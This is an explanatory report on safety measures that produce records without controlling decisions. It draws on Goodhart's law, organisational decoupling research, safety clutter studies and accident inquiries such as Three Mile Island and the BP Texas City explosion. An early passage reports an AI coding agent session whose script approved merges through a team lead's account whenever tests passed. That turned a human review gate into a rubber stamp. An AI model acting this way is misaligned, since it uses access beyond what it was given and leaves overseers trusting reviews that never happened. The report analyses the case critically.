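# Safety measures that are reported and audited but do not control the system

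## What it means for a safety measure to be reported but not to control anything

A safety measure is any check, rule, alarm, review, certificate or setting that an organisation says keeps a system safe. Most safety measures leave a trace, such as a signature, a log entry or a green light on a screen, and managers, auditors and regulators often see only that trace. Usually the trace comes from a working restraint, but sometimes the signatures and green lights keep appearing although the restraint has lapsed or never existed. In this state, called decoupling, people report the measure as working although it has no influence on the decision it should govern. Researchers and investigators have described decoupling in engineering, medicine, software and, more recently, the governance of AI.

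*Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup that required a passing automated test and one approval from an account other than the author's before a change could be merged into the main copy of the code. Anyone reading the merge history would take that approval for a second opinion. But the team also used AI coding agents, and one agent session ran a script that read the test results on a proposed change and, if every test had passed, submitted an approval through the team lead's account. Such an approval added no information beyond the test result. For a few days around the end of September, during security repairs, administrators also switched enforcement of the rule off and on around individual merges, so a missing approval would not have blocked a merge while enforcement was off.

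The gate still had some effect, because the script approved only changes that had passed their tests, and enforcement stayed on from 3 October. But the script's approvals and those the lead gave after reading the code would both appear under the lead's account, so a count of approved merges would not distinguish between them.

### The control chain

A safety measure acts through a control chain, the path from a condition in the world to a measurement, a record, a decision and finally the system's behaviour. Take a gas alarm. Gas leaks from a pipe, a sensor registers it, a technician logs the reading, a supervisor orders a shutdown and a valve closes. Four links join these stages, and any one of them can break while the others hold:

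- Condition to measurement: the sensor hangs upwind of the pipe and reads zero during a leak.
- Measurement to record: the sensor reads high, and the technician copies yesterday's normal figure into the log.
- Record to decision: the log shows the high reading, and the supervisor signs off the shift without opening it.
- Decision to behaviour: the supervisor orders the shutdown, and the valve has no power.

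An inspector could find a sensor, a log, a supervisor's signature and a valve in each of these four plants, but the gas flows in all of the plants anyway.

Dashboards, checklists and labels are records of safety measures, not controls. A dashboard usually counts activity, such as alarms tested, reviews completed and staff trained. A checklist records someone's statement that a step took place. A label or certificate records an earlier judgement, and the thing it describes may have changed since. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) makes this point about model cards and datasheets, the standard documents that describe an AI model or the data behind it. They describe a system's properties at one moment, but they run no checks, enforce no limits, and cannot detect when the running system has drifted from its description. A buyer may still learn a good deal from such a document, but it would be a mistake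 to count it as a restraint on the system.

A record can lack useful information even when nobody has falsified it. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) tested how language models follow policy in financial decisions. In one setup, 27 percent of the deferrals, the cases a model held back instead of deciding, contained no information relevant to the decision. The model's decisions there were moderately accurate, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the problem. The paper calls this "governance-task decoupling".

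A system can also behave badly despite good records. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) describes two ways this happens at companies that deploy AI agents. A company may comply with the rules on paper while nobody really owns the agent or knows how to roll it back. Or it may document ownership, approvals and rollback plans thoroughly while the agent still behaves unsafely. When the measure is a person watching a system, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that the person's mere presence can create "an illusion of control".

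*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that an effective review gate connects the reviewer's decision to an enforcement point, so that a rejection changes what the system can do next. It notes that the existence of one review queue "did not establish causal power", and advises teams to check that a rejection blocks every path to the action. The gate produces the same paperwork whether or not the system can bypass it.

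*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines "causal power" more exactly, as an agent's ability to bring about a real change in whatever matters in the situation. For an overseer, this means changing some part of the system or its effects. The paper contrasts causal power with "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to influence the system, such as a stop button that malfunctions or a workplace that by default disregards what the overseer does. According to the paper, an effective overseer also needs enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. The knowledge depends on the links that lead up to the record, so a working stop button does not help an overseer whose sensor reads zero.

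### A test for causal role

Causal power belongs to a person. The matching property of a check or a review is its causal role: a measure has a causal role if changing its result, with all else held fixed, would change the decision. As a formula, the size of the effect is

P(proceed | do(result = pass)) − P(proceed | do(result = fail))

where P(proceed | ...) is the probability that the organisation goes ahead under the stated condition. The word "do" comes from the mathematics of causal inference. It means that somebody sets the result by intervention, whatever the reviewer actually found, and leaves everything else alone. Imagine reaching into the review system, changing one "pass" to "fail", and then watching whether the release still goes out. An effect of 1 means that the result settles the matter. An effect of 0 means that it makes no difference.

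Two invented software firms show what the formula detects. Each prepares 200 releases in a year and has reviewers examine all of them. The reviewers at each firm flag 12 releases as unsafe.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases reviewed | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Unflagged releases shipped | 188 of 188 (100%) | 188 of 188 (100%) |
| Flagged releases shipped | 12 of 12 (100%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
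| Difference between the two rates | 0 points | 75 points |
| Dashboard | "100% reviewed" | "100% reviewed" |

An override is a decision to go ahead despite a safety measure's signal to stop. One override proves little, since the flag may have been a false alarm. Firm A overrode its reviewers' flags 12 times out of 12, and firm B did so 3 times out of 12. When a firm overrides every flag, as firm A did, the flags probably don't affect what it ships.

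Neither dashboard contains a false statement. A common way to detect problems is to compute the reporting gap, which is the reported rate of compliance minus the rate that independent measurement finds. If a hospital ward logs 95 percent of its required checks as done and an observer counts 60 percent, the gap is 35 points. At firm A the gap is zero because the reviews took place. A large gap is good evidence that the record is inaccurate, but a gap of zero does not show whether anyone acts on the record.

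The table does not prove that B's review works or that A's does not, although its figures suggest both. It gives the rate of shipping among releases that happened to be flagged, whereas the formula concerns releases on which someone has set the flag, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose that the 9 releases firm B held back had such bad faults that they would not install, and that the release team would have held them with or without a review. If the team ignores flags, the same 191 releases ship whether someone sets all 200 results to "pass" or all 200 to "fail". Both probabilities are then 95.5 percent and the flag has no effect. The table still shows a difference of 75 points because the faults caused both the flags and the delays.

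Firm A's record of shipping all 12 flagged releases has other possible explanations. Its programmers may fix the worst faults beforehand because they know a review is coming, leaving only minor ones to flag. Having a review would then change the releases a good deal even though its findings changed nothing, and detecting this would require comparing releases with and without a review. The 12 flags may also all have been minor ones that the firm was right to override. And 12 is a small sample. If firm A held back one flagged release in five on average, it would still ship 12 in a row about 7 percent of the time.

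A third firm, whose reviewers flagged nothing all year, would be even harder to judge. Without any failed results, readers could not calculate how often it ships after a failure, or tell from its figures whether its review would stop a bad release.

The formula has a limit of its own, which the fintech startup illustrates. With enforcement on, withholding the approval would have blocked the merge, so the approval had a full causal role. What it lacked was any dependence on the quality of the code beyond the tests. To cover the whole chain, the intervention has to start at the condition:

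P(proceed | do(condition = safe)) − P(proceed | do(condition = unsafe))

If someone adds a flaw to a proposed change and the tests cannot detect it, the script approves the change just as readily. Strictly, decoupling means that the result does not influence the decision. But the system is just as unprotected when the result no longer depends on the hazard, and the records are just as tidy. This report later discusses how an auditor can carry out such interventions without doing harm.

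### Goodhart's law and its variants

Writers on this subject often cite Goodhart's law, which describes a related failure. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply. Each tended to choose the monetary figure that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the figures the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart commented at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In his own account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

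The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the growth of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Measure" here means a metric, not a safety measure.) Under Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it, and the more it will also distort the process it is meant to monitor.

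*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the mechanisms behind these sayings. It describes a regulator who has a goal G but cannot act on it directly, and so allows only states where a metric M reaches a threshold. Pressure on M can then make M and G diverge in four ways.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure M equals the goal G plus a random error, choosing the highest values of M also tends to select large positive errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Similarly, if a company ranks its plants by fewest reported accidents, some of the top plants will be careful and others will have had a lucky year. If true safety and luck vary equally across plants and both follow a bell curve, on average half of a plant's lead over the mean is luck.

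Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes a metric outside the range in which its relationship to what it is meant to measure was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their tolerance. If near-miss reports fall from forty a month to thirty, there may well be fewer near misses, but if they fall to none, it is more likely that people have stopped filing reports.

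In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action breaks the connection between the metric and the goal. The purest form is metric manipulation, in which the regulator changes the metric and nothing else. For example, a teacher might raise grades without the pupils learning any more, or a plant manager might close every overdue maintenance ticket on the last day of the quarter without doing the work.

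Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. They also place Campbell's law in this group. Another example is a contractor who earns a bonus for zero recorded injuries and persuades injured workers to take the week as holiday.

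Metric manipulation and adversarial Goodhart can make a safety measure completely uninformative. If someone records "pass" whatever the inspection found, the result is the same for safe and unsafe conditions. Under regressional Goodhart, the metric is noisy but still tracks its goal on average, so it remains informative, though people trust it too much. Extremal Goodhart falls somewhere between, depending on how much of the relationship between the metric and the goal holds outside the familiar range.

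How badly a proxy fails under pressure to optimise it is disputed, even in theory. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows, as its title indicates, for a benign outcome as well as bad ones. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic about AI systems that developers optimise very hard. They describe a strong case in which the proxy becomes negatively correlated with what the developer wants, so that improving one worsens the other. They think this is plausibly the default under strong optimisation, and that nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point is. Their argument is about training general-purpose AI and does not transfer directly to a hospital checklist, where the pressure is far weaker, and Goodhart himself described only a tendency.

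Decoupling is different because decisions don't follow the metric, even if it is accurate. Goodhart's law, by contrast, needs somebody to act on the metric. People corrupt an injury count because bonuses and contracts depend on it, and decisions still follow the count even when it no longer tracks the hazard at all. Nobody had any reason to pressure firm A's reviewers, who may have been right about all 12 releases, but the firm shipped everything anyway. Lowering the stakes attached to a metric can protect it from Goodhart effects, but it would do nothing for firm A.

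Decoupling can also exist from the start, as with a stop button that no one ever wired to the machine. Goodhart's law is different, because *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) describes it as concerning regularities that were real at first and depended on the institutions of their time.

The two failures can also occur together. Goodhart observed that authorities that have set a target often want to show they met it, and may ignore it when they see the people they regulate manipulating the outcome. Officials then keep publishing the corrupted number as evidence of success, though they know not to rely on it.

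### Policy-practice decoupling, means-ends decoupling and weak measures

The word "decoupling" comes from research on organisations, where it has two established senses. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) reviewed 60 articles and gave both definitions in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but fails to implement it or regularly violates it. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy, often using considerable resources, but the policy is only weakly linked to the result it was meant to achieve. In one of their examples of means-ends decoupling, the partners in a research consortium put substantial resources into a joint project and still missed its goal.

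The wording of a policy can determine whether a case is means-ends decoupling or policy-practice decoupling. If firm A's policy is "we review every release", the firm follows it fully but gets no safety from it, which is means-ends decoupling. If the policy is "we do not ship a release that reviewers have flagged", the same conduct broke it 12 times, which is policy-practice decoupling. An organisation that commits only to activities such as reviewing, assessing or consulting can therefore keep every commitment without binding itself to any decision, and an auditor who tests only for compliance will have nothing to report.

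Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that means-ends decoupling has become the more prevalent and more consequential of the two kinds of decoupling, as outside pressure for accountability pushes organisations to do what their policies say. They expect it to make internal structures more complicated, keep organisations in perpetual reform and divert resources from core goals. Jabbouri and colleagues agree about the trend. Both works draw on existing studies that were not designed to count cases, so the claim about prevalence is an informed judgement rather than a measured rate.

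Means-ends decoupling also includes cases where a measure does control decisions. Suppose a firm's reviewers check only that every file carries the correct copyright notice, and the firm holds back any release that fails. The result completely determines whether the software is released, but it has nothing to do with whether the software is dangerous. If the firm presents the review as a safety measure, the means are decoupled from the end even though the firm always acts on the result.

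A measure that works but is too weak is also different from a decoupled one, though critics easily confuse the two because the resulting harm can look the same. Suppose 20 of a firm's 200 releases contain a dangerous fault, the reviewers find 2 of them, and the firm holds both back for repair. Eighteen dangerous releases still go out, and the dashboard again shows "100% reviewed", but without the review all 20 would have gone out. Better reviewers would help this firm, because each extra fault they found would keep one more dangerous release off the market. If Firm A hired the same reviewers, it would collect more flags but still ship the flagged releases.

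## Theories and interview studies of why organisations keep safety measures that change nothing

Firm A, the invented software company that shipped every release its reviewers had flagged, still paid those reviewers for a year. The firm may have wanted only to look safe, it may have set up the review in good faith and never checked what happened to the flags, or its managers may have sincerely believed that holding a review made them careful. Researchers have defended versions of all three explanations, and the right remedy depends on which one is true. A larger fine might deter a firm that fakes its review on purpose, but it would do little to change a firm that believes in its review.

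### Legitimacy, accountability and audit

In a classic 1977 account, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and that doing so earns legitimacy whether or not the structures help. These structures often fit badly with the daily work, so the organisation keeps the two separate and the work goes on as before. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with schools. A principal may announce a formal scheme to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if they do, the school may play down its measures of achievement, which obscures whether the scheme worked.

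This can happen without anyone lying, and it may be sensible for the school, since it satisfies officials without disrupting lessons. If Meyer and Rowan are right, organisations under the same outside pressure should adopt similar measures whatever their hazards, and the measures should change little about how they work. The organisations should also show little interest in checking whether the measures work, because a bad result could damage the legitimacy they already have.

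Bromley and Powell build on this account, claiming that means-ends decoupling is becoming more common. In Ali and colleagues' summary of the argument, people now regard an organisation that ignores its own policy as morally at fault, so adopting a policy without following it no longer earns legitimacy. A firm that has promised an ethics review therefore has to hold one. But outsiders can confirm that the review took place far more easily than that it made a product safer, so the pressure on the firm does not extend to results. Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling mostly where outcomes are hard to measure, where people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and where the organisation answers to conflicting demands. Safety outcomes are often hard to measure, since a year without an accident may be due to luck rather than effective controls.

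In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits come to check an organisation's system of controls and not the work itself, and that organisations learn to make themselves easy to audit. Auditors cannot watch everything a large organisation does, so they check whether a procedure exists, whether a manager is responsible for it and whether there are records of its use. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the controls work.

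The safety researcher Drew Rae of Griffith University in Australia says in a podcast interview, Safety Labs by Slice's *How To Reduce Safety Clutter*, that companies write their safety manuals for auditors. He says that when researchers check who opens the electronic documents, it is mostly the safety department preparing for an audit. He tentatively puts some of the blame on regulation that lets companies choose how to manage their risks but requires them to demonstrate that they are safe. A contractor told Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, that four or five external auditors review the firm's system in a 12-month period, each with a different view of what it should contain.

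### Faking a control as a financial decision

Deliberate deceit has a simple economic model. A firm that cares only about money fakes a control when

R > p × F

where R is the yearly cost of the real control, p is the chance that somebody detects the fake in a given year, and F is the penalty. Suppose the real control costs $200,000, the penalty is $1 million and the chance of detection is 5 percent. The expected penalty is then $50,000, and the firm fakes the control.

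Fake paperwork also costs something, and the firm could skip even that. If the paperwork costs $20,000, and an auditor would notice its absence 90 percent of the time, the firm has three options:

| Option | Yearly cost | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real control | $200,000 | none | $0 | $200,000 |
| Paperwork only | $20,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Nothing | $0 | 90% | $900,000 | $900,000 |

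If an auditor looks only for documents, this firm has a strong reason to produce them and almost no reason to run the control. Faking stops paying once the chance of detection rises above 18 percent or the penalty rises above $3.6 million. If the real control also removes a 2 percent yearly chance of an accident that would cost the firm $10 million, faking costs $270,000 in total, which is more than the real control. Under this model, faking should therefore be most common where other people bear the harm, or where the harm comes long after the managers have moved on.

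The idea that firms correctly weigh the cost of paperwork against the penalty explains expensive, useless paperwork less well. Rae imagines a company that spends $100,000 on defensive paperwork to avoid a $50,000 fine that may never come. The spending would not be worthwhile even if the fine were certain. He adds that documents that look like a token effort can make prosecution more likely. If firms keep such paperwork anyway, something other than a correct calculation must explain it.

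The model also assumes that the firm knows its control is fake. It leaves out cases in which an engineer installs a working alarm in the wrong place, a check slowly loses its purpose as the equipment changes, or managers have convinced themselves that a test works. Safety researchers have written mostly about cases like these.

### Tests that give confidence without finding problems

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe safety activities that create more confidence than their findings can justify. They call this probative blindness, and apply the term to a single use of a test or review, since the same technique may work well elsewhere. To find examples, they listed the safety activities that preceded four accidents, using the official reports. They kept activities that people had expected to provide information about safety, that concerned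 a cause of the accident, and that had not changed the decision-makers' beliefs. They excluded activities that had alerted people to a problem without leading to an effective response. Firm A's review would count as probatively blind only if its managers had never taken the flags seriously.

One of the four cases concerns the lithium batteries of the Boeing 787. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston, and nine days later another failed in flight and forced an emergency landing. In 2006 their Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had driven a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this one documented test that such a fault would not spread to other cells or start a fire. The company also scanned every finished battery for defects, but investigators later found that, at the settings used, the scanner could not show the debris and wrinkles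 it was meant to detect.

The French company Thales then used GS Yuasa's figures in its own analysis, Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed Boeing's. Each step added confidence, but none of the three organisations found the mistaken assumption about how a fault would spread. According to Rae and Alexander, the resulting assessment put the likelihood of a cell venting smoke below one in ten billion flight hours, but both incidents happened within the first 52,000 flight hours.

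Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness, and the battery case illustrates all of them:

- Strong prior belief in safety: GS Yuasa had over 14,000 similar cells in service, and none had overheated uncontrollably.
- A shift of purpose from safety to compliance: the accident report describes many activities that complied with the rules and were still inadequate.
- Success that means finding no problems: the analysts set out to demonstrate that the battery met numerical targets.
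- A strong desire for certainty: the FAA was worried enough to set nine special conditions for the batteries, then accepted fairly weak evidence that Boeing had met them.
- Too little capacity: reviewers missed unsupported assumptions, and investigators recommended more training for them.
- Separation from design and operations: GS Yuasa knew batteries but had limited knowledge of aircraft, and ran the nail test on a development unit below the maximum operating temperature.
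- Difficulty in responding to bad news: anyone who challenged the analysis would have reopened a plan that all the parties had already agreed.

Rae and Alexander offer these conditions as cautious hypotheses and add that they are present in many, if not most, organisations that work with safety-critical systems. Because the conditions are so common, they are poor predictors of which test will fail. Researchers would have to compare organisations where the conditions are strong with others where they are weak, including organisations that had no accident, to find out whether the conditions cause the problem.

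Unchanged beliefs are also an unreliable sign of blindness. An inspector who correctly reports that a weld is sound may change nobody's mind, but the inspection was still good if the inspector would have reported a crack. Rae and Alexander avoid this problem by counting only activities linked to a cause of the accident, which is possible only after an accident.

### Safety clutter and why it accumulates

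In 2018 Rae, David Provan and others coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but contribute nothing to the safety of operational work. Rae says the group never ran a study of clutter as such. Its researchers pooled what they had seen during weeks or months at workplaces for other projects, where they watched people work and sat in on meetings. They then asked safety practitioners which of their tentative conclusions they would dispute. This method probably made the findings less dependent on people with a grievance, but it did not measure how much safety work is clutter.

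Their main finding is that organisations require more evidence to remove a safety measure than to introduce one. Rae first became interested when a general manager for safety complained to him about the "Take 5", a short risk assessment that workers fill in before a task. The manager could have introduced the form on a whim, but to remove it he needed the board's approval and evidence that it was not working. Nobody had asked for evidence that it would work. In myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, Rae's colleague Mohammed Ibrahim Shire reports the same pattern in all the organisations they studied and calls the result a "ratchet effect".

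Several ordinary motives lead organisations to add safety measures without removing old ones. Accident investigations and audits end in recommendations to do more. Rae knows of one famous exception, the inquiry into the Clapham Junction rail crash in London, which criticised the accumulation of railway rules. Each manager who receives a report wants to contribute something to it. Managers also fear blame if they remove a check and an accident follows, but risk little personally by keeping a useless one. These motives don't require deceit or even an outside audience, so this explanation, unlike Meyer and Rowan's, predicts that a measure will survive after everyone outside the organisation has lost interest in it.

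In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan (2020) describes a company whose drivers filled in a form with their route and planned breaks. The company later installed a system that tracked every vehicle in real time, but the drivers kept filling in the form. When Provan asked why, staff first said they needed to know where people were, then agreed that they probably didn't need the form any more. Lim and colleagues heard almost the same story from a contractor, possibly about the same company.

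Provan also describes a mining site that was proud of its pre-task risk assessments. When he asked the managers how they knew the process worked, they said people were filling in the cards. He and the staff then read all of the month's roughly 8,000 cards. Two identified a hazard. The same worker had filled in both on consecutive days, about a broken machine, and had put off the job each time. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so the worker did it and went back to ticking the boxes.

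This anecdote comes from a consultant who advises companies on the subject. Filling in a card may have made someone look around before starting, even if they listed no hazard, but the managers had no evidence of that either. On the third day, the job went ahead even though the worker had already reported a hazard twice.

Two later studies looked for clutter directly. Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people from Australian contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies in construction. An employers' representative said that nobody read safety documents of 60 to 90 pages, so firms had added a short card covering the same hazards. For *Safety clutter* (2026), Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues held three full-day focus groups with 29 experienced practitioners, and one researcher spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. They sorted the clutter into 11 types, most of which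 start out useful and become waste through poor design, delivery or use. The asymmetry appeared here too, as companies often responded to a serious event with blanket requirements that went well beyond the original risk, according to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), a summary from an Australian professional body.

### Ethics staff in technology companies

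Ali and colleagues studied people whose job is to make AI products fairer and less harmful. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Of the 25, 21 were mainly current or former ethics workers, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars.

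The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle, but they lacked the authority to require a change before a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and companies judged teams by launch dates, revenue and user numbers. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a product launch. An intern's team had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on; the same intern had three bosses in three months.

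The control chain usually broke between the record and the decision, but some interviewees did change products by finding allies, getting involved early or presenting an ethical problem as a matter of product quality. Whether a concern had any effect could depend on who was at the meeting, so an auditor could not predict it from the company's AI principles. A small minority described mandatory impact assessments that could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval. Others thought a checklist would not fix much by itself but could bring in an expert reviewer.

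These findings fit Bromley and Powell's prediction that organisations isolate such work from their core business. Ali and colleagues approached ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. But the fit is weaker evidence for decoupling theory than it looks, because the researchers used that theory to interpret the interviews and did not test it against the incentive model or the ratchet, either of which the interviews could also support. Product teams had a financial reason to ignore advice, which could explain the findings without anyone having pretended anything.

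### The case for symbolic measures

Some researchers think safety measures should not be judged only by the accidents they prevent. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, separate "safety work", activities done mainly to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, which may also help to prevent injuries. A critical blog post, *Smoke screen safety*, lists their four kinds of safety work. Social safety affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety proves it to outsiders, administrative safety establishes and follows rules, and physical safety changes the work environment. For example, a director's site visit might prevent nothing that day but make a worker more willing to report a fault next month.

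Symbolic measures can also start to have real effects. In 2010 András Tilcsik published a study of a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure largely for show. The people it hired to run the procedure believed in it, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use the procedure to allocate money. If this happens often, a regulator who abolishes every empty measure will also abolish some that would later have worked.

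Tilcsik's case shows that a symbolic measure can become a working one, but it covers only one agency, and the change depended on believers who stayed and were promoted. Ali and colleagues describe conditions that make such a change less likely. Reorganisations scattered their interviewees' contacts, promotion went to people who met product targets, and one man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected that he would have to be the whistleblower. Rae and Provan's argument applies more widely, but it justifies the activity, not the claim people make for it. A company can value a site visit for morale, but it creates a danger if it counts the visit as a barrier against explosions and leaves out a barrier that would work.

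The extent of the harm from symbolic measures is less certain than their critics suggest. Provan says that clutter makes organisations less safe. Rae is more cautious and calls harm the area with the least evidence, though he describes supervisors who in extreme cases leave the shop floor at midday to do paperwork. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports on a project with Griffith University at an Australian water utility. The project found that safety documents had little to do with keeping crews safe on routine jobs and that removing clutter raised productivity. However, serious accidents are rare, and one programme of routine work could easily miss a small increase in their risk. Lim and colleagues warn that the consequences of removing supposed clutter remain untested, and that firms may remove something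 protective by mistake.

### How common decoupling is

None of this work measures how often organisations keep safety measures that change nothing. Lim and colleagues asked people about clutter, which made it likely that people would report it, and the ethics workers who agreed to talk may differ from the many who refused. Accident cases are no better for estimating how common the problem is. Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) argue in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* that researchers go wrong when they draw conclusions about normal work from accidents, which are unusual by definition. They also point out that hardly anyone has tested whether safety cases, the structured arguments that many industries rely on to show that a system is safe, make systems safer.

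Provan came closest to counting such measures by asking a safety team of about 150 people at one large organisation to rate some 25 activities by how much they reduced risk. The team gave more than half of the activities a neutral rating. This suggests that the people who run the measures have a good deal of doubt about them, but the ratings are opinions, and a measure can work even if its operators doubt it.

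To estimate how common decoupling is, researchers would need to randomly sample safety measures, including ones nobody complains about, and test whether each affects a decision. Rae and Alexander suggest starting more modestly, by asking how often safety activities in ordinary operation lead to significant changes in a design or in how people work. A low rate could mean that the activities are decoupled or that the plant had few problems to find.

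## What accident inquiries found behind working indicators and complete paperwork

Interviews and workplace studies can show that people ignore a safety measure, but they seldom show what it would have done in an emergency. Investigators can often find this out after a serious accident by examining the equipment, reading internal messages and comparing instrument readings and documents with what was happening at the time. Five sets of inquiries, covering nuclear power, oil refining, aviation and data security, found safety measures that appeared to work but did not control the hazard.

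### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. When the pressure fell, the control system signaled the valve to close, but the valve stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal.

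The command failed at the last link of the control chain, between decision and behaviour. The light took its information from a point before that link, so it would have looked the same whether or not the valve closed. An inspector who compared the light with the signal would have found it accurate. But the operators needed to know the valve's position, which the light did not measure, so for them the broken link was the one from condition to measurement.

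Emergency pumps started automatically and forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The operators had learned to keep the water in one tank at a set level, and they feared that the whole system was filling up. Unaware of the leak, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Water no longer covered much of the core, which was severely damaged. Investigators concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not cut the flow. The misleading light therefore caused much of its harm by helping to persuade the operators to override a working safety system.

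Other instruments pointed to a leak, but the operators had little chance of picking out those readings. Over 100 alarms sounded in the early stages, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged the alarms ran more than two hours behind.

A similar failure had occurred in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, and operators interfered with the emergency pumps. There was no serious damage because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and the operators shut a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do. More than a year before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal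 memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core.

The plant also had filters to remove radioactive iodine from the air in two of its buildings. They performed worse than designed because improper use had already exhausted part of their charcoal. The NRC had waived the required test for one building's filters and had never required a test for the other's.

### Texas City: an accurate count of the wrong thing

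In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 170. That August the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to form an independent panel on safety at its American refineries. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the panel. Although BP paid for it, Merritt judged its work thorough and independent in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*.

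The Baker panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) agreed that BP had greatly reduced personal injuries. But the trade journalist Uchenna Izundu reported that BP had taken this improvement as a sign of good process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. The Department of Energy (2007) said in an advisory to its staff that the injury figures had given BP false confidence. According to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*, the panel's consultants found that BP had ignored dangerously thin pipes, let equipment tests fall overdue or did them badly, and failed to learn from near misses.

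This could have happened even if every injury report was accurate, because the injury figures didn't measure the condition of the equipment. A count of slips and falls contains almost no information about the thickness of a pipe. Managers could have checked their own list of overdue tests to see whether a company careful about ladders was also careful about corrosion, as they might reasonably have hoped.

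Counting explosions would not have worked either, because they are too rare. Suppose one refinery has a 2 percent chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 0.2 percent chance. The first is ten times as dangerous, but it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through five years without one, compared with 99 percent for the second. Managers therefore need to count something that happens more often, and injuries are an obvious choice because companies already count them. Small leaks, thin pipes and late inspections are also frequent, and they are steps towards an explosion.

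Three Mile Island's owner similarly tended to treat passing the NRC's licensing examination as proof that an operator had received good training. But the examinations were fairly routine, and the training simulator had not been programmed to reproduce the conditions that the operators later faced.

### The Nimrod: a safety case for an aircraft already in service

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, serial number XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a complete safety case. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team wrote the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review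 of Books.

The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the safety case contained many errors and missed the most important dangers. His summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, names two fire risks that the safety case should have identified, one from a duct that carried hot air and the other from a modification that let the aircraft refuel in flight.

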